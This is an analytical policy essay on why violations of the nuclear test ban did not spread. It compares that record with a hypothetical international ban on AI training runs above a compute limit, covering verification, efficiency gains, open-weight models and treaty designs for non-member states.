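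In 1995, France and China had just joined the other nuclear powers in promising "utmost restraint", but both still wanted data, so they tested. Bunn records that even friends and allies condemned them. China lost some financial assistance, France lost the chance to bid for some military sales, and consumers boycotted French products. Both countries finished their tests and signed the CTBT. Their desire for data outweighed the norm at that point, although the norm may have limited how long they kept testing.

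Since then India has come closest to having both the need and the freedom to test. Doubts about its hydrogen bomb have given it a technical reason to test for 28 years, but it has nuclear trade to lose. China's restraint would be stronger evidence for the norm, because China has a plausible technical need and no comparable trade agreement that depends on its moratorium. But outsiders know very little about what China's leaders have considered, and the United States disputes that China has refrained from testing.

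The United States spends billions of dollars maintaining its warheads without explosive tests, although a single test would cost a small fraction of that. This also suggests that it values not testing, but the comparison is rough because one test could not replace a programme that checks the whole arsenal every year.

The best evidence would be records of a government that wanted to test and decided against it. In May 2020 American officials reportedly discussed a test as a way to intimidate Russia and China during arms talks, but no test followed. Documents showing whether they dropped the idea because of the cost, the laboratories' advice or the expected outcry abroad would be better evidence than another decade without tests.

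### The trigger clause in American law

India's first test of 1998 removed a legal barrier to American testing. In 1992 Congress had passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more over the next three years, and banned them after 30 September 1996. The law's trigger clause, quoted by Bunn, provided that if another country tested after that date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

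China's last acknowledged test, on 29 July 1996, came two months too early to have this effect. India's test on 11 May 1998 met the condition and ended the American ban. The clause applied to a test by any foreign country, whether or not that country threatened the United States. It did not require the United States to respond, and the United States has not tested since.

American restraint after the 1998 tests counts against a simple version of contagion, in which each state holds back only as long as every other state does. But it does not show whether the United States held back because of the norm or because it had little need to test. The United States had signed the CTBT and was therefore obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but Clinton also saw no need for tests to keep American weapons reliable. His behaviour before the CTBT existed suggests that the second reason mattered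 a good deal. He used none of the 15 tests that a 1992 law allowed, and when China tested in October 1993, he ordered preparations for an American test but never carried one out.

The clause did cause lasting damage. Congress had not replaced the ban by October 2025, when Trump announced that the United States would resume testing. Representative Dina Titus and Senator Ed Markey then introduced bills to block explosive tests, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). If no country had tested after September 1996, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal the ban. Instead, Congress needed to pass a new one, probably over his veto. This is the most direct way the second-tier tests weakened restraint among the first tier, and it resulted from how American legislators had written their own law.

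### The Senate's rejection of the treaty

Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997, where two Republicans, Majority Leader Trent Lott and Foreign Relations Committee Chairman Jesse Helms, kept it from reaching a vote. Lott later used the South Asian tests as a new argument against the CTBT, calling it "an unverifiable treaty overtaken by events".

The phrase combined two complaints. The first was that if India and Pakistan would test regardless, a ban would restrain only the countries that obeyed it, including the United States. The second was that if, as treaty opponents stressed, monitors had missed India's announced explosions of 13 May, other states might cheat without being caught. But Clinton said the same events made ratification more urgent. Bunn hoped that Indian and Pakistani signatures would pressure Lott and Helms to allow a vote.

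In 1998 the Senate voted 49 to 44 to pay the American share of the preparations for the treaty. Lott read the narrow margin as a "strong signal" that the Senate would reject the treaty itself, which needed 67 votes. Bunn warned that bringing the treaty to the floor too early could set back the effort to end testing indefinitely. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it 51 to 48, with one senator voting "present".

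The treaty fell 19 votes short, and the tests probably account for few of them. Republican presidents and candidates had opposed a complete ban since Reagan. Only four Republican senators voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it. Opponents also made arguments unrelated to South Asia, especially that simulations might not be enough to keep American warheads reliable. No comparable vote was held before May 1998, so it is unclear whether the tests changed any senator's position. The number of votes in favour barely changed between the funding vote and the final one, although the two votes were on different questions.

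The Senate's rejection of the treaty harmed it more than the tests had. China has not ratified because the United States has not, according to Horschig, and Russia later gave the same reason for withdrawing its ratification. The tests would share the blame for both if they had decided the Senate vote, but that is unlikely because the treaty fell 19 votes short.

### The threats of 2023 to 2026

Horschig counts six nuclear tests this century, all by North Korea, and at least eleven threats to test. Most of the threats she lists came from Russia, and most of those depended on what the United States did. A count of explosions alone would miss these threats, even though a threat from a state with thousands of warheads may weaken the norm more than a small test by a new nuclear state.

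| Date | Step | Reason given or target named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Putin says Russia should be ready to test if the United States does | American testing |
| November 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification of the CTBT | Parity with the United States |
| December 2024 | A Russian deputy foreign minister says Moscow is considering steps towards testing | Trump's earlier attitude to the treaty |
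| October 2025 | Trump orders testing "on an equal basis" | "Other countries' testing programs" |
| November 2025 | Putin orders officials to draft proposals for a possible test | Trump's announcement |
| Early 2026 | The United States accuses China of a test in June 2020 | China |

Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test first. Putin has in effect given Russia its own trigger clause, which only an American test can set off, so another North Korean test would not meet his condition. Horschig finds that Russian nuclear threats tend to increase when the war in Ukraine is going badly for Moscow, which suggests they serve mainly to discourage Western help for Ukraine.

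Trump's order is harder to interpret. In the post announcing it, he ranked the Russian and Chinese arsenals second and third behind the American one, then referred to other countries' testing programmes without naming the countries. Lewis and Stein note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Those were tests of delivery systems, not nuclear explosions, and the United States regularly tests its own missiles. Vice President JD Vance said the order was meant to make sure the arsenal works, and mentioned only Russia and China as other nuclear powers.

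In a television interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret deep underground. He also named North Korea and Pakistan. His reasons therefore included second-tier states, though he seems to have added them to a complaint about his two main rivals. He alleged that they were testing now, and did not argue that their earlier tests had freed the United States to test.

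The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), given to a UN committee on 31 October, blamed China's rapid build-up and Russia's new weapons for the lack of progress on disarmament. It did not mention India, Pakistan or North Korea. It said that the United States was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". That falls short of renouncing the treaty, so the United States probably still has a duty as a signatory not to test, though it has probably made that duty easier to abandon.

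Official explanations are imperfect evidence, since a major power would not want to justify a test by pointing to North Korea's example. But the timing supports them. If the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests had encouraged the major powers, we would expect threats to test in 1998 or between 2006 and 2017. Instead, Washington, Moscow and Beijing condemned the tests. In September 2016, after North Korea's fifth test, the five recognised nuclear powers also stated that any nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the CTBT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). In Horschig's data, the Russian threats begin in 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine and more than five years after North Korea's last test. The American discussion of testing in 2020 concerned talks with Russia and China.

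The argument that the violations did not spread to other states is also weak because it relies on a count of open tests, which would miss a tiny secret explosion that violated the norm. China is accused of conducting such a test in June 2020, but it denies this, and the seismic data cannot settle the matter. American officials had made similar accusations against Russia in reports from 2018 to 2020.

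If the accusations are true, the norm has been weaker among the leading powers than the public record suggests. But the motives Horschig suggests for China concern its own new weapons and American missile defences, not a North Korean precedent. Even false accusations could lead to tests, because Trump has promised to match other countries' tests and Putin has promised to match an American one. An ambiguous tremor could therefore start a series of tests without the involvement of any second-tier state.

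People who study the subject mostly fear that a test by a major nuclear power would lead other states to test. Bunn predicted in 1999 that China and Russia would probably follow an American test, and that India and Pakistan might come next. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association expects much the same today. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that any resumption would risk "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race", Lederer reported. No major nuclear power has openly tested since 1996, so these forecasts remain unproven. But a test by a rival with a large arsenal gives a government a reason to respond, whereas India's tests gave the United States only a precedent. By September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant was reporting that the American approach had put the major powers' voluntary moratorium in doubt.

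### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes almost every year on a resolution supporting the CTBT. The votes offer a rough measure of whether governments' public support fell after each violation.

| Vote | Preceding test or threat | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (adoption of the treaty) | French and Chinese tests | 158 | 3 | 5 |
| 1999 | India and Pakistan, 1998 | 158 | 0 | 6 |
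| 2006 | North Korea's first test | 172 | 2 | 4 |
| 2009 | Second test | 175 | 1 | 3 |
| 2013 | Third test | 181 | 1 | 3 |
| 2016 | Fourth and fifth tests | 183 | 1 | 3 |
| 2017 | Sixth test | 180 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 | Trump's order to test | 176 | 1 | 3 |

The 2025 count comes from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The Assembly's 1998 resolution deploring the South Asian tests won far fewer votes, at 118. Many governments were evidently more willing to support a ban in general than to criticise two developing countries for breaking it.

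No second-tier test visibly reduced support for the treaty. Some of the rise in support after 1999 came from new UN members, and small changes from year to year may be due only to absent delegates. In 2025 even the least popular paragraph of the resolution passed by 151 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions.

The American vote has changed more than most, shifting with the presidency. The United States voted against the resolution in 2006 under George W. Bush, supported it under Obama, abstained during Trump's first term, and cast the only vote against it in 2025. A campaigner quoted by IPS wrongly called the 2025 vote the first American "no". Russia, China, France, Britain, Israel and Pakistan all voted for the resolution in committee in 2025. India abstained, and North Korea, which for years had usually been the only opponent, did not vote.

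The votes are weak evidence of what governments would do, because supporting the resolution commits a government to nothing. Pakistan supports it but has not signed the treaty, and Russia voted for it two years after withdrawing its ratification. The Assembly's wider voting on nuclear weapons also looked stable in 2026. According to Japan's foreign ministry, the Assembly adopted Japan's annual disarmament resolution on 3 December by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, almost the same result as the year before. That resolution covers much more than testing, so it is only a rough indication of support for the ban.

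## How a banned AI training run differs from a banned nuclear test

When India, Pakistan and North Korea broke the testing norm, the recognised nuclear powers had little left to learn from explosions, few other states had a device to explode, and monitoring stations could detect a test from far away. A ban on large AI training runs would start without most of these advantages.

A training-run ban forbids training an AI model above a set limit, usually a number of computing operations. Like the CTBT, it is an event ban, so a state could own as many chips and models as it liked, as long as nobody there carried out a run above the limit. No international ban of this kind exists.

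### What the limit would count

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, computers pass enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it predicts the text better. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks such as writing working code. The size of a training run is the total number of additions and multiplications performed in both stages. A limit of 10²⁶ would allow a hundred trillion trillion of these operations.

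The size of a run depends on the hardware and the time:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated that the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) could carry out about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At that rate, about 9,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, so a developer might need two or three times as many.

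A treaty would also have to define which operations belong to one run. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) writes that the company built the model on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and added much more reinforcement learning. If the limit applied to each stage, a developer could divide one large project into several legal ones. If it applied to everything that went into a model, inspectors would need the model's whole history, including any stages another company carried out.

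Governments can also use a number of operations as a threshold for regulation. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). A developer that crosses such a threshold takes on extra duties but may still train its model.

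### What people have proposed

The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that both countries would move their AI chips into data centres that the other could inspect. They would also set a shared limit on how capable models may be, and raise it together.

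In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers could use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to go below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to pass a specific milestone.

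Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought limiting perplexity would help, but less than other measures, partly because developers could game the limit. For instance, a company could train a very capable model on text without the letter Z, and the model would predict ordinary text badly. Pretraining perplexity also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

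Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants slower progress but not a ban. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

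Many employees of AI companies favour international action. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people at leading companies signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Policymakers, however, were still struggling to find consensus in September, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

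None of these proposals would permanently forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations. Such a ban is still worth examining because it would be the simplest kind and the closest to the CTBT.

### How cheaper training weakens a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured this by putting models and tests on a single scale, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of about threefold. At the sixfold rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ after *t* years.

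| | Operations, at sixfold a year | H100s needed for 100 days | Operations, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 9,000 | 10²⁶ |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,500 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 250 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The chip numbers use the sixfold column and Epoch AI's generous assumption about speed. Chip performance per dollar also improves by about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with the sixfold trend, this would cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $13 million in one year and $1.6 million in two.

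A treaty that kept the limit at 10²⁶ operations would therefore slow progress without stopping it. After two years, a legal run could produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to train today. The parties could instead lower the limit sixfold each year, which would hold capabilities roughly steady. But within two years they would be forbidding runs on a few hundred chips, and many more companies and institutions would have reason to object.

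On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). This suggests that a limit of 10²⁶ is already too high. If the world had banned larger runs at the start of 2026, Anthropic could still have trained most of its models.

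"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion of the disclosure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. If so, the limit would have covered the models that most worry supporters of a ban, at least until the compute needed for training fell by another factor of three.

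The example may also exaggerate how much a small developer gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. Leading companies also keep some of their methods secret. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a newcomer state might not match it with the same chips. These points could add years to the estimate, but training would still become cheaper.

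### How the two kinds of event compare

| | Nuclear test | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can detect | Seismic waves, recorded thousands of kilometres away | A data centre and its power supply, but not what its chips are computing |
| Harm from one violation | Usually small in itself; the weapons take years to build up | Anything from negligible to catastrophic, depending on the model |
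| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| First tier's need for the act | Low since the mid-1990s | High, and central to the leading companies' business |
| Possible newcomers | A few states with bomb material | Any state that can obtain enough chips, and fewer are enough each year |

### Whether outsiders could detect a run

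Unlike a nuclear test, a training run sends out no signal that can be detected around the world. The largest data centres are hard to hide, because they can use as much electricity as a power station produces. But a satellite image does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the ban would forbid only some training.

Outsiders know little about the computing behind AI models, even at a company as closely watched as Anthropic. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic said people had generally overestimated the computing its models needed, and that the leading laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. When outsiders cannot estimate the size of a published model's training run, they will struggle to prove that somebody crossed a numerical limit.

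A finished model's abilities are also poor evidence of how large its training run was, because a developer might have reached them with an enormous run or with a smaller one and better methods. Seismologists face a similar problem when they estimate a bomb's yield, but they don't need the yield to show a violation, because the CTBT bans nuclear explosions of every size. A ban on training runs could hardly do the same, since companies, universities and hobbyists all train small models, so monitors would have to measure a run as well as detect it.

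A training-run ban would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for two countries to monitor each other's sites would take one or two years to develop. It should be easier to install in places that have agreed to it, and a newcomer state outside the ban would have no obligation to accept it. The CTBTO, by contrast, could record North Korea's tests without the country's permission.

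Violators might also reveal themselves, as India, Pakistan and North Korea all did. A company that wants customers has to release its model. A government that wants an advantage in cyberattacks has more reason to stay silent, and it can use its model without releasing it.

### How much harm one violation could do

An underground nuclear test usually does little direct damage. A state then needs years to build an arsenal, which gives other governments time to object, impose sanctions or negotiate. The testing norm could absorb North Korea's first test partly because little changed in the weeks after it.

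Many violations of a training-run ban would be minor. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would probably differ little from a legal one trained with 9 × 10²⁵. Such a violation might do more harm by weakening the agreement than by producing the model.

Supporters of a ban are more concerned about a model that helps people make biological weapons, or that its developers cannot control. AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of it if the present race continues. If that is right, a single violation could have irreversible effects, and it would help very little if governments all agreed afterwards that it had been wrong.

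But a state that breaks the rule might not reach that point quickly. In the 2040 plan, the United States and China would locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and a government might use the hidden remainder for a secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners estimate such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have far fewer chips than everyone else.

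That estimate came before Anthropic's disclosure. backslashN argued that the lower figures were bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power, and another forum user concluded that secret projects must be easier than the planners had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how many operations the most dangerous capabilities require. Nobody has established that number, which largely determines whether a violation would resemble a small nuclear test or something much worse.

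### Why copying matters so much

A nuclear test gives a state data and confidence in its bomb design. If the state shares the design, the recipient still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium for each bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan's customers bought equipment and plans but still needed years of industrial work.

A training run produces a file of weights, which its developer may publish or a thief may steal. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing a model's weights lets other organisations run and modify it on their own computers. One run above the limit could therefore supply a hundred countries that had done no banned training themselves. Counting violators, as one can count states that have tested nuclear weapons, would be a poor way to measure how far the banned model had spread.

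Downloadable models are close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best models that companies sold without releasing the weights. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare for.

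Even with the longer delay, a newcomer state can save a great deal by starting from such a model:

1. It downloads weights that another developer has already paid to pretrain.
2. It carries out only the post-training, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.
3. It can use the downloaded model to write code, generate training examples and help with the research.

It is uncertain how far post-training can go. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable models whose pretraining was equally good and found that later ones were more capable. They improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. This suggests that a state could make substantial progress without ever carrying out a large pretraining run, though Ivanov warns that the result may not apply if a limit forces everybody to rely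 on post-training.

A model is easy to copy, but using it on a large scale takes many chips. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A state with the model's weights and a few hundred chips could serve far fewer users, or run far fewer automated researchers, than one with millions of chips.

### Whether the leaders could do without large runs

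The five recognised nuclear powers gave up testing when they needed it least. AI companies still make money by replacing their models, often within months, and larger training runs remain one way to improve them. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Anthropic's figures suggest that outside estimates like these can be too high, but companies still expect to do more large runs, which makes the runs much harder to ban than tests the nuclear powers had already given up.

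The leaders in AI also fear each other. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks is a real sacrifice, but the United States had gone four years without a nuclear test when the CTBT opened for signature.

Some evidence suggests that the first tier could manage with fewer operations. Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If so, a limit at that level would hold back the leading companies less than it appears to, because better algorithms could substitute for larger training runs as computer simulations did for the nuclear powers' tests.

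If the leaders could keep advancing through better algorithms, a limit on training operations would be easier for them to accept and less effective at slowing them down. Newcomers with weaker algorithms could then complain, much as India did in 1996, that the limit freezes their progress while the leaders continue by means they lack. Their complaint would be stronger than India's in one respect, because AI has many peaceful uses and nuclear tests have almost none.

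### Who could become a newcomer

The small number of chip suppliers is the best reason to think that few states could break a training-run ban. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Only a few factories can make them, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Almost any newcomer state would therefore have to buy or rent chips from companies in the countries that would lead the ban, or in those countries' close partners.

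Those two leading countries also own much of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States could assemble 27 million H100s for a national project from existing hardware and future purchases. Such a project could carry out about 3,000 runs of 10²⁶ operations in the time a state with 9,000 H100s would need for one.

But a newcomer does not need to match the leaders, only to exceed the limit or reach the capability that the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose it has a fraction *f* of the chips that this capability requires today, and that efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. If it can use the new methods, the number of years it has to wait is:

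t = log(1/*f*) / log(*g*)

A state with a hundredth of the necessary chips would wait about 2.6 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 4.2 years if it improves threefold. With a thousandth, it would wait 3.9 or 6.3 years. Buying more chips would shorten the wait, while secrecy about new methods could lengthen it.

Some public institutions already have the skills to train an AI model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. This shows that a small, wealthy country can train its own model without a large commercial AI company, though not that Switzerland could match the leading companies or would want to break a ban.

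The small share of chips that could stay hidden under the 2040 plan is also large in absolute numbers. If the United States had 27 million H100s and inspectors failed to find 1.5% of them, about 400,000 would remain. Those chips could carry out about 45 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 100 days. Inspectors could account for nearly every chip and still leave somebody able to break a fixed compute limit many times, though powering and staffing such a project in secret would be difficult.

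### The case that the analogy holds

Control over chips is the first argument a defender of the analogy should make. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to coordinate dozens of exporters after India's 1974 test, whereas a few governments could control most of the supply of advanced AI chips before a newcomer state carried out a banned run. If they did, that state might face a harder task than Pakistan did.

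A newcomer would also probably be behind the United States and China. India's first explosion came 29 years after the first American one and gave India nothing that the United States lacked. If the limit were close to the existing frontier, a newcomer's first forbidden model might have few capabilities that American and Chinese models lacked. The United States and China would still have far more chips to run their models and defend against the new one. They could condemn the violation and keep to the ban, as the nuclear powers did in 1998.

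The nuclear record supports this argument, because recent threats to resume testing came mainly from rivalry among the leading powers. American and Chinese leaders would probably also worry much more about each other's training runs than about a third country's.

Restraint by the leaders in AI could even make newcomers weaker, whereas a pause in American nuclear testing did nothing to make a North Korean bomb less powerful. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less valuable research to steal. The same should apply to other states that depend on the leaders' models and methods.

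### The case against it

All of this depends on the newcomer remaining behind and short of chips, and under a fixed limit both conditions become less likely to hold over time. The leaders stop at the limit, or at least slow down, while cheaper training lets more states reach it. A newcomer could then overtake leaders who had stopped improving their models, whereas the end of American testing did not make India any more dangerous to the United States.

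The first violation might also give others access to the banned model. If the newcomer published the model's weights, the two leading countries would have to decide whether their companies could use a model those companies were forbidden to train. Allowing it would reward the violation, but forbidding it would put law-abiding companies at a disadvantage against anyone who downloaded the weights.

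Chip controls can delay this situation only while dangerous training needs many chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a laboratory could train a dangerous model on ordinary academic hardware, no agreement that relies on verification rather than trust would work, because anybody could hide a few supercomputers. It expects laboratories to reach that point in decades at most. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the gain exceeds a thousandfold in four years, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

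The analogy is therefore most useful for a ban that lasts a few years and sets a limit well above what newcomers can reach but well below the level at which a single violation would be a disaster. Whether such a limit exists depends on how many operations it takes to train a model with dangerous capabilities. Judging by the Anthropic figures, that number may be lower than most planners had assumed.

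## How a ban on AI training runs could deal with newcomer states

Most plans for limiting AI training start with an agreement between the United States and China, which would not bind other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty has unusually detailed provisions for states that stay out.

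### What the proposals would do about non-members

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force. They expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, relies on chip export controls and an international agency that sets computing limits.

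| Proposal | Limit | Treatment of non-members | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No run above 10²⁴ operations; no post-training of older models above 10²³; monitoring above 10²² | Members sell them no AI chips or chip-making equipment | Sanctions at members' discretion; sabotage or military action as a last resort |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No fixed number; rivals judge which projects are dangerous | Suppliers keep chips from "rogue actors", including small pariah states | Sabotage, up to attacks on data centres; fines, prosecution and supply bans for smugglers |
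| *Keep the Future Human* | A limit on operations, which the agency can lower | Export controls restrict their access to advanced hardware | Members enforce the limit through their own laws |

The MIRI limit is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, exceeded it with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That presumption would apply to a newcomer that trained its own version of DeepSeek-V3.

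MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-members, though they would not have to enforce it themselves. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would check what they ran. Joining would therefore bring a benefit, much as the NPT offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

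Other drafts share parts of this design. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would ban AI systems above a computing threshold that its members agree on. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build a non-proliferation agreement on existing chip export controls. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold above which developers would need outside audits, and a network of government institutes that could pause work they judged too risky.

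Governments have not gone nearly as far. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A dialogue could eventually produce a training limit, but these announcements concern communication and weapons.

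*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills for domestic bans in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The threat of prison might deter an American executive but would do little to deter a foreign government.

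### Whether one defection frees everyone else

India's first test of 1998 ended the legal ban on American testing, because Congress had written into the law that the ban would lapse if another country tested. The MIRI draft has no such clause. A member may leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty jeopardise its supreme interests, the same condition as in the CTBT. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

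A newcomer's forbidden run could easily count as an extraordinary event, so members could still withdraw, but withdrawal would be slow and expensive. These terms are more credible for a small member than for a leading one. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which supervises the removal of chips, and it is hard to imagine either surrendering its chips to the other.

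The nuclear record supports leaving out any automatic release from the ban. Washington did not need to test in 1998, and the trigger clause gave it only a freedom to test that became dangerous 27 years later. But an AI newcomer, unlike India, might overtake leaders who had stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day have to weigh the danger of another party's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

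After a defection, members would need some response between doing nothing and leaving the treaty. The draft contains a possible mechanism, although it was probably meant for tightening limits. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the training limits for 30 days, after which the Council must approve the change. Members could use a similar procedure to raise the limit together, by a fixed amount and for a fixed time. Loosening the rule because somebody broke it would set a bad precedent, but it would be better than letting the United States and China each decide alone how large a response they need.

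### Whether penalties are automatic

The Glenn Amendment imposed its penalties on India and Pakistan automatically and contained no waiver, but Congress began lifting them within two months to help wheat growers. Penalties that depend on agreement between states can also be unreliable, since Russia and China could block new ones against North Korea once they had other reasons to protect it.

The MIRI draft makes most penalties discretionary. If the Council finds that a member broke the rules, it "may" demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. It decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block penalties against a friendly state. Any member may also act alone against a member or non-member, starting with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, using cyberattacks or military force. The Council reviews such an attack afterwards, but an attacker with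 a seat on the Council could probably block a finding against itself.

A narrow, automatic penalty seems to fit the nuclear cases best. Members could stop selling chips and renting computing power to any state that carried out a forbidden run, under a rule that also set the conditions for ending the penalty. This would limit the state's ability to carry out another run and would harm bystanders less than a general trade embargo. Chip makers would still lobby against the penalty, as the wheat growers did against sanctions, because they would lose sales. But a government that wanted to lift the penalty for an unrelated reason would have to change the rule openly.

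### Whether a defector can come back, and at what price

India eventually gained nuclear trade that it could lose by testing again, whereas North Korea stopped testing and got no lasting relief.

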